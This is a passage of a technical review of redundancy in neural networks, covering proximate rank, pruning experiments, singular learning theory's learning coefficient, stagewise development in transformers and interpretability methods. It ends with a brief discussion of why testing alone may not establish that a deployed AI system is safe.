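Farrugia-Roberts cautions that the theorem concerns only the worst case. The networks in the proof are pathological, with weights balanced precisely between several low-rank regions, and the problem may be much easier for trained networks. The clustering problem k-means is also NP-complete, yet a simple algorithm often solves it well in practice.

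A loose bound can be useful too. If the greedy algorithm returns 40 for a network with 100 units, then some parameter within ε compresses to 40 units. A result of 95 would be much less informative, because the true minimum might be far lower.

These are good reasons to try the algorithm, but only experiments can show whether training produces easy cases. The width also affects how much a low bound implies about the function. Each outgoing weight may change by ε, and a tanh unit's output can be close to 1, so these changes alone could shift the output of a 1,000-unit network by almost 10 when ε = 0.01. Changes to different units would often offset each other, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

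Farrugia-Roberts acknowledges a more basic limit, which is that a network can be approximately compressible without being near any reducible parameter. Practical compression usually has to preserve outputs only on realistic inputs, and very different weights can compute similar functions. For example, if a network's single unit computes tanh(x + 10), its output for inputs between −1 and 1 differs from 1 by less than one ten-millionth, so a constant could replace it. But the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, so the network's proximate rank with ε = 0.1 is still 1.

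### Redundancy in trained networks

No study appears to have measured the proximate rank of trained networks, even though the greedy bound would take little compute for a layer of a few thousand units. The closest case may be the 10-unit students that Şimşek and colleagues trained on a 4-unit teacher. The students' surplus units duplicated or cancelled one another, so their proximate rank should be about 4 even for a very small ε. Other experiments test for redundancy in the units' outputs or in the network's response to changes in its weights.

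In *Frivolous Units* (2019, published at AAAI in 2021), Casper, Boix and colleagues asked why image classifiers don't get worse when they have far more units than they need. They trained networks at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times it, and looked for two kinds of dispensable unit. "Prunable" units can be deleted with little effect. Finding the largest deletable set is NP-hard, so they deleted units at random and recorded how many test images the network still gave the same label. They used correlations and principal component analysis to detect "redundant" units, whose outputs are linear combinations of other units' outputs.

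Both kinds became more common in wider networks. In ResNet18 and Inception-v3 classifiers for the ImageNet dataset, prunability grew much faster than the network, while redundancy grew at about the same rate as the network. Two sets of AlexNet classifiers differed only in their initialisation, but as width increased, one became much more robust to deletion and the other mainly developed correlated units.

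Farrugia-Roberts sees a "striking resemblance" between these units and Sussmann's conditions, and cites them as evidence that lossless compressibility matters in practice. But the resemblance is in the units' outputs on a dataset. Two units can have highly correlated outputs on a set of photographs but quite different incoming weights, in which case no small change to the weights would make the units identical.

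Casper and colleagues also point out that a unit can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose two identical units have outgoing weights 51 and −49. Merging them gives a single unit with outgoing weight 2, but deleting either one without adjusting the other leaves a weight of 51 or −49, which changes the result greatly.

This distinction helps to explain a more recent experiment. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) compared pruning with a measure that doesn't depend on individual units. They rank directions in parameter space, each a fixed combination of changes to all the weights, by how strongly a small step in that direction changes the network's outputs. Starting with every weight at zero, they then restore the trained weights along the top k directions only. The "behavioural recovery rank" is the smallest k that brings the error down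 to a chosen level.

The main test used a random teacher with 10 hidden ReLU units and students with 3 to 20, over five independent runs. Each additional student unit adds 21 weights and biases. It raised the recovery rank by an average of 10.8 directions up to the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 beyond it. Matveev and colleagues also estimated from the data where the slope changes and got 9.5 units, close to the true 10. So most of the degrees of freedom that surplus units add have little effect on the function, at least at moderate error levels. With a much stricter error target, the rank kept climbing because many weak directions started to matter.

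Three standard pruning methods didn't find this redundancy. One removes the smallest weights, another removes the weights with the least estimated effect, and the third removes whole units. All three kept more parameters as the students grew wider than the teacher, and none retrained the network after deleting weights or units.

Much of the gap closed when the experimenters recalculated the best outgoing weights after each removal. Deleting whole units then left a nearly constant number of parameters, close to the level for the teacher, although the two methods that delete individual weights still kept more in wider students. One would expect this if many surplus units resemble the pair with weights 51 and −49. Such units can be removed, but only if another unit takes over their contribution, as in Sussmann's conditions for merging.

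On real data, the recovery rank showed no sign of levelling off. In MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 units each, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Matveev and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the wider networks were still using their extra capacity, although final accuracy barely changed, ranging from 95.3% to 97.1%. They ran training only once for each width, and their accuracy targets went no higher than 92%, about what a linear classifier achieves. The recovery rank therefore levelled off clearly only on a task where a small network was certain to suffice.

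The recovery rank can't replace proximate rank. It counts directions instead of units, and because each direction involves every weight, storing even one takes as much space as storing the whole network. Like proximate rank, it also has the drawback that it can differ between parameters that compute the same function.

### Compression with exact equivalents

Pruning approximates a network by replacing small weights with zeros, which can put it exactly on the reducible set. The file usually stays the same size because the weight matrices still store the zeros. In *Squeeze-Release*, Denkin, Åkerholm and colleagues (2026) rewrite such a network as a smaller one with the same function, up to rounding. They then turn the remaining zeros into small random values and repeat the cycle.

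Another way to compress a network is to keep every unit but choose the equivalent parameter that takes the least space to store. In *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, Koike-Akino (2026) tried this on small language models by reordering units, rescaling them and changing the internal coordinates of attention layers, then measuring each candidate's size after compression with Zstandard, an ordinary file compressor. For SmolLM2-135M, the best exact equivalent saved 14,416 bytes out of about 208.5 million, or 0.007%. The search used only symmetries that exist whether or not any unit is redundant, so the small saving isn't evidence that the model has no redundant units.

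Accepting small changes in behaviour allowed far larger savings. By rounding off the last digits of some weights and setting others to zero, Koike-Akino reduced the compressed size of SmolLM2-360M by 23.3%. Accuracy on five language tasks changed by less than half a percentage point, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 2.35% on one of them. Increasing the reduction to 23.4% roughly doubled the rise in perplexity, to 5.02%.

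## Singular learning theory, generalisation and interpretability

Statisticians also encountered redundant units while studying how much a network can learn from a limited amount of data. They found that the standard formulas fail when the network has more units than it needs.

### The Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter a model's predictions. If the data are the network's outputs plus Gaussian noise, the matrix entry for two weights is the product of the output's derivatives with respect to them, averaged over the inputs and divided by the noise variance. The matrix isn't invertible if these derivatives are linearly dependent as functions of the input, which means that some combination of small weight changes has no first-order effect on the output at any input.

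For the tanh network, the derivatives are

∂f/∂aᵢ = tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ), ∂f/∂bᵢ = aᵢx sech²(bᵢx + cᵢ), ∂f/∂cᵢ = aᵢ sech²(bᵢx + cᵢ), ∂f/∂d = 1,

where sech² is the slope of tanh. Each of Sussmann's four conditions makes them dependent. If aᵢ = 0, two of the derivatives vanish. If bᵢ = 0, the derivative with respect to aᵢ is a constant, and so is the derivative with respect to d. If two units have equal or opposite (b, c), their derivatives with respect to a are equal or opposite.

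The converse is harder to prove. *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* sketches a proof, and Fukumizu published the full version in 1996. The proof extends the derivatives to complex inputs, where each unit's activation has infinitely many poles. If no unit is redundant, the poles of different units can't all cancel, so the derivatives are linearly independent. Fukumizu states the theorem for logistic units, but rescaling the weights and shifting the output bias turns these into tanh units. So if every input has positive probability density, the Fisher matrix is singular exactly at the reducible parameters.

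Fukumizu needed the inverse of this matrix to choose informative training examples, so his method deletes redundant units during training. With N examples, it removes or merges a unit if doing so changes the output by less than A/N in mean square, where A is a small constant. Because the method compares outputs instead of weights, it can remove units that proximate rank misses, such as the earlier tanh(x + 10).

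In ReLU networks, the Fisher information matrix is singular almost everywhere. Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that it is singular whenever a hidden unit has at least one nonzero weight or bias, because a ReLU unit can be rescaled without changing the function.

### What replaces the parameter count

Classical statistics assumes that, given enough data, the likelihood near the best weights looks like a bell curve in every direction. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* (Carroll, 2023) shows how integrating that bell curve produces the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which gives a model with d parameters a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n for n examples. If the Fisher matrix isn't invertible, the bell curve is infinitely wide in some direction and the calculation fails.

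The derivation of BIC fails when a candidate network has too many hidden units, which is a problem for anyone using BIC to choose that number. But the criterion may still work. Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons*, proves by a different method that suitable criteria, including BIC, select the true number of units as the amount of data grows.

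Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the bell-curve calculation. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over all parameters and updates it on the data. The probability that ends up in a region W of parameter space depends on the region's free energy, and lower free energy means more probability. Under certain technical conditions, Watanabe's formula is

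Fₙ(W) = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n + smaller terms,

where w* is the best parameter in the region and Lₙ(w*) is its average loss on the n examples. The learning coefficient λ takes the place of d/2. In a regular model, where the classical assumptions hold, the two are equal. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller.

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum. λ is defined as the exponent for which V(ε) shrinks like ε to the power λ as ε shrinks, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more parameters remain within a strict loss limit.

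### The model a tanh(bx)

A tanh network with one hidden unit and no biases computes f(x) = a tanh(bx). If the true function is zero, then for small b the mean squared error is close to a²b² times the average of x², because tanh(bx) is close to bx. The error is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, and these perfect solutions form a cross in the (a, b) plane.

Now compare a²b² with a²+b², the kind of loss that a regular two-parameter model has. Within the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, the areas with loss below ε are:

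| ε | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the first area by a factor of 100 but the second by a factor of only about 7. The exact areas are πε and 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ is 1 for the regular loss and 1/2 for the cross.

This difference affects how well the model generalises. If the model can represent the true function, the expected error of Bayesian predictions on new data, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, is about λ/n. When the true function is zero, the unit is redundant and the expected error is about 1/(2n). When the true function is 2 tanh(x), only the weights (2, 1) and (−2, −1) compute it. The model is regular at both points, so the expected error is about 1/n, twice as large.

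The gap between λ and half the number of weights grows with width. *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (Aoyagi, 2019) gives exact values of λ for tanh networks without biases. With one input, one output and a true function of zero, λ is 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1 for one, two, three and four hidden units. For 100 units, λ is 5, while half the number of weights is 100. If the true function needs one unit and the network has 101, λ is at most 6, while half the number of weights is 101. Surplus units therefore worsen a Bayesian learner's generalisation, but by far less than their number suggests.

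### Rank and the learning coefficient

Rank and λ both measure simplicity, but λ can change when rank does not. The zero function has rank 0 in a network of any width, while its λ rises from 1/2 with one unit to 5 with 100. Rank depends only on the function, whereas λ also depends on the surrounding parameters, the loss and the data. For instance, if every input were x = 0, all values of a and b in a·tanh(bx) would fit perfectly and λ would be 0.

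Even the full set of perfect solutions doesn't determine λ. Replacing tanh(bx) with its square gives the model a tanh²(bx), which still computes zero exactly when a = 0 or b = 0. The perfect solutions form the same cross, but the loss near the origin now behaves like a²b⁴ and λ falls to 1/4. The loss rises more slowly as b moves away from zero, so a larger volume of parameters is almost perfect. Farrugia-Roberts's description of the functional equivalence class locates the perfect solutions, but calculating λ also requires the shape of the loss around them.

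Counting flat directions doesn't give the right number of effective parameters either. Every second derivative of a²b² is zero at the origin, which would suggest that the model has no effective parameters. Twice the learning coefficient is 1, which is more sensible because the loss isn't zero everywhere.

### Why degeneracy might favour simple solutions

The free energy formula describes a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. For example, suppose a simple solution has λ = 5 and a complex one has λ = 50, but the complex one's loss is lower by 0.01 per example. Its greater accuracy lowers its free energy by 0.01n relative to the simple solution, while its greater complexity raises it by 45 log n. Ignoring the smaller terms, the Bayesian learner favours the simple solution until n reaches about 49,000, and the complex one after that. If the two solutions had the same loss, the learner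 would always favour the simple one, which would also give it lower error on new data.

On this argument, a large network can generalise well because its many redundant parameters make simple solutions take up a disproportionate share of the parameter space. The mathematics is sound for Bayesian learning with plenty of data. But λ/n describes the error of predictions averaged over the whole posterior distribution, on new data from the same source, and this simple form requires a model that can represent the true distribution. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that a single trained network will generalise well to unfamiliar inputs.

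The more serious objection is that nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and can stop long before it has explored the regions a Bayesian learner would weigh, so a region's large volume doesn't by itself show that gradient descent will reach it. Supporters of the theory have replied mainly by estimating λ in networks trained by gradient descent and checking whether it changes when the networks do.

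### Measuring degeneracy during training

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports such measurements on two small transformers. Farrugia-Roberts, a co-author, led the writing of the main text of the final version, published in 2025. One model had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 and learned linear regression "in context", meaning each input contained several examples of a new linear relationship and the model had to predict the next value.

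To estimate λ at a given point in training, the researchers started from the current weights and took many small, noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards the starting weights. They then compared the average loss along the way with the loss at the starting weights. If the landscape is very degenerate, the steps easily find other low-loss weights, and the estimate is low. Over training, the estimates rose and fell with brief plateaus in between, and the researchers used these plateaus to divide each run into five stages.

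| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position and learns common phrases |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attention heads begin to track the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Heads that continue repeated patterns form |
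| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Ignores the examples and predicts about zero |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples in the input |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
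| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

Other random seeds gave similar divisions. In the regression model, statistics based on second derivatives did not show the stage boundaries clearly, which supports using λ instead of simpler measures of flatness.

In most stages the loss fell while λ rose, as the free energy formula predicts for a Bayesian learner that receives more data. But one would expect a network to become more complex as it learns, whatever the reason. Hoogland and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and don't claim to have shown that changes in degeneracy cause changes in the model. They also identified the stages first and then looked for changes in behaviour. The network is learning many things at once, so some measure will probably change during almost any long stretch of training.

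The stages in which λ fell are the most relevant to Farrugia-Roberts's thesis. In the fourth regression stage, a large fraction of the weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. The researchers conjecture that this explains part of the fall in λ. These weights going to zero resembles Sussmann's first condition, where a zero outgoing weight leaves a unit's other weights free to vary, but it happened in a transformer whose designers hadn't arranged for a smaller network to suffice. Existing theories of how networks develop don't explain the stages in which λ fell. Lowering λ at constant loss reduces the free energy, but the usual Bayesian account describes transitions to higher λ.

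There is also a technical gap, because λ is defined at a minimum of the loss but the researchers estimated it throughout training. Earlier tests suggest that the estimator still behaves well at points that are not minima, and the estimates were stable when the pull towards the starting weights was strong enough. The changes in λ are therefore easier to trust than its absolute values.

The study only partly answers the Bayesian objection. It suggests that λ is a useful measure of what happens during gradient descent, but doesn't establish that gradient descent favours low λ for the same reason a Bayesian learner does. The most direct comparison the paper cites is a 2023 study of small autoencoders by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues, in which gradient descent and Bayesian learning both jumped between ways of encoding the data, with sudden changes in the estimated λ.

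### Removing degeneracy to interpret a network

Redundant weights also get in the way of interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes from its weights and activations. Bushnaq and colleagues identify three structures inside a network that leave its weights free to vary:

- **Dependent activations.** If one unit's output is a linear combination of the others' outputs on every training input, weights into the next layer can change without any effect. Each such dependence frees as many weights as the next layer has units.
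- **Dependent gradients.** If the final output doesn't respond to some direction of change in a layer, the weights feeding that direction are free, at least to second order.
- **Synchronised ReLUs.** If two ReLU units are active on exactly the same training inputs, the network can mix their signals and undo the mixing in the next layer.

Sussmann's conditions are special cases of the first two. A unit with zero outgoing weight receives no gradient, and constant, duplicate or opposite units have linearly dependent outputs once the constant function is included. But the definitions here refer only to the training inputs, which makes dependence much more common. The units in an irreducible layer of 100 tanh units are linearly independent over all real inputs, but on 50 inputs they must have at least 50 independent linear dependences.

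The standard λ isn't quite suited to counting this freedom, because two different functions can have the same loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use a "behavioural loss", the mean squared difference from the trained network's own outputs. They also measure volume at a chosen loss level ε instead of letting ε go to zero. For the one-weight loss c²w² + w⁴ with small c, the quartic term dominates until ε falls to around c⁴, and the measured λ is close to 1/4. At much smaller ε, it is 1/2. As with the ε in proximate rank, the user has to choose the loss level, and the paper leaves open how.

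The same framework suggests why networks might divide into modules. Free directions in separate modules can't interfere with each other, so their degeneracy adds up. In the loss a²b², by contrast, a and b are each free only while the other stays at zero. But the argument holds the connections between modules fixed, and the paper acknowledges that real networks might have many more non-modular solutions.

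Bushnaq and colleagues propose removing the first two kinds of freedom by describing each layer in new coordinates, the "interaction basis". The method first drops directions in which the activations don't vary and rescales the rest to equal variance. It then rotates the coordinates to line up with the directions that most affect the output, and drops directions that have no effect on it.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that uses each layer's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. In a transformer trained on modular addition and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it isolated features relevant to the computation better than principal component analysis. In the language models GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M, the features were no easier to interpret and their interactions remained fairly dense. The paper concluded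 that the method in its current form could not be applied to large language models. One possible reason is that a change of basis can't produce more features than the layer has dimensions, while language models may represent more features than that. Removing redundancy in the weights wouldn't separate those features.

### One function, different representations

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, September 2026) strengthens the case for dealing with redundancy before interpreting activations. The paper studies networks with one hidden layer. It describes a network's internal representation by how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs, a common way to compare artificial networks with each other and with brains.

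They first trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and found two families of solutions. By adding redundant units to such solutions, they could make the representations of two networks nearly uncorrelated even though both computed exactly the same function. They could also make networks with different functions look very similar.

For example, on the planes of two-unit networks for 2 tanh(x), changing the spare unit's incoming weight and bias changes the hidden activations but not the output. Duplicating a unit gives its activations more influence on the similarities, and in ReLU networks, rescaling units can adjust that influence continuously.

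Theiss and colleagues prove that, for ReLU and similar activation functions, the range of possible similarity scores between a network and a fixed reference grows with width until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. When there are few test inputs relative to their dimension, as with a small set of images, the score can generally come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 50 such images, 1,224 units beyond the minimum are always enough to reach the full range. With so few inputs, a high score is weak evidence that two wide networks compute in the same way.

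These statements describe which representations are possible, but training may reach only some of them. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, if training selects the equivalent parameter with the smallest sum of squared weights, the surplus features disappear and the representation is unique at every sufficient width. Weight decay, a standard training method that penalises large weights, pushes training towards this parameter but does not guarantee reaching it. The interaction basis should also remove the variation in this setting, since it drops directions with no effect on the output and merges duplicates.

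### The later argument about alignment

Farrugia-Roberts has since connected this line of research to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. They conclude that testing alone cannot establish that a widely deployed system is safe, and call for a mathematical theory of how structure in the data shapes structure inside a model, and how both affect generalisation.

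The free energy formula gives one reason to take this seriously, since it has terms for accuracy and complexity but none for what the developers wanted. In the example with λ = 5 and λ = 50, the complex solution might be the intended rule and the simple one a shortcut that is right nearly all the time. A Bayesian learner would keep the shortcut until it had seen about 49,000 examples. Whether gradient descent balances accuracy and complexity in the same way in large models is an empirical question. Measuring λ alone couldn't identify which of the two rules a model had learned.
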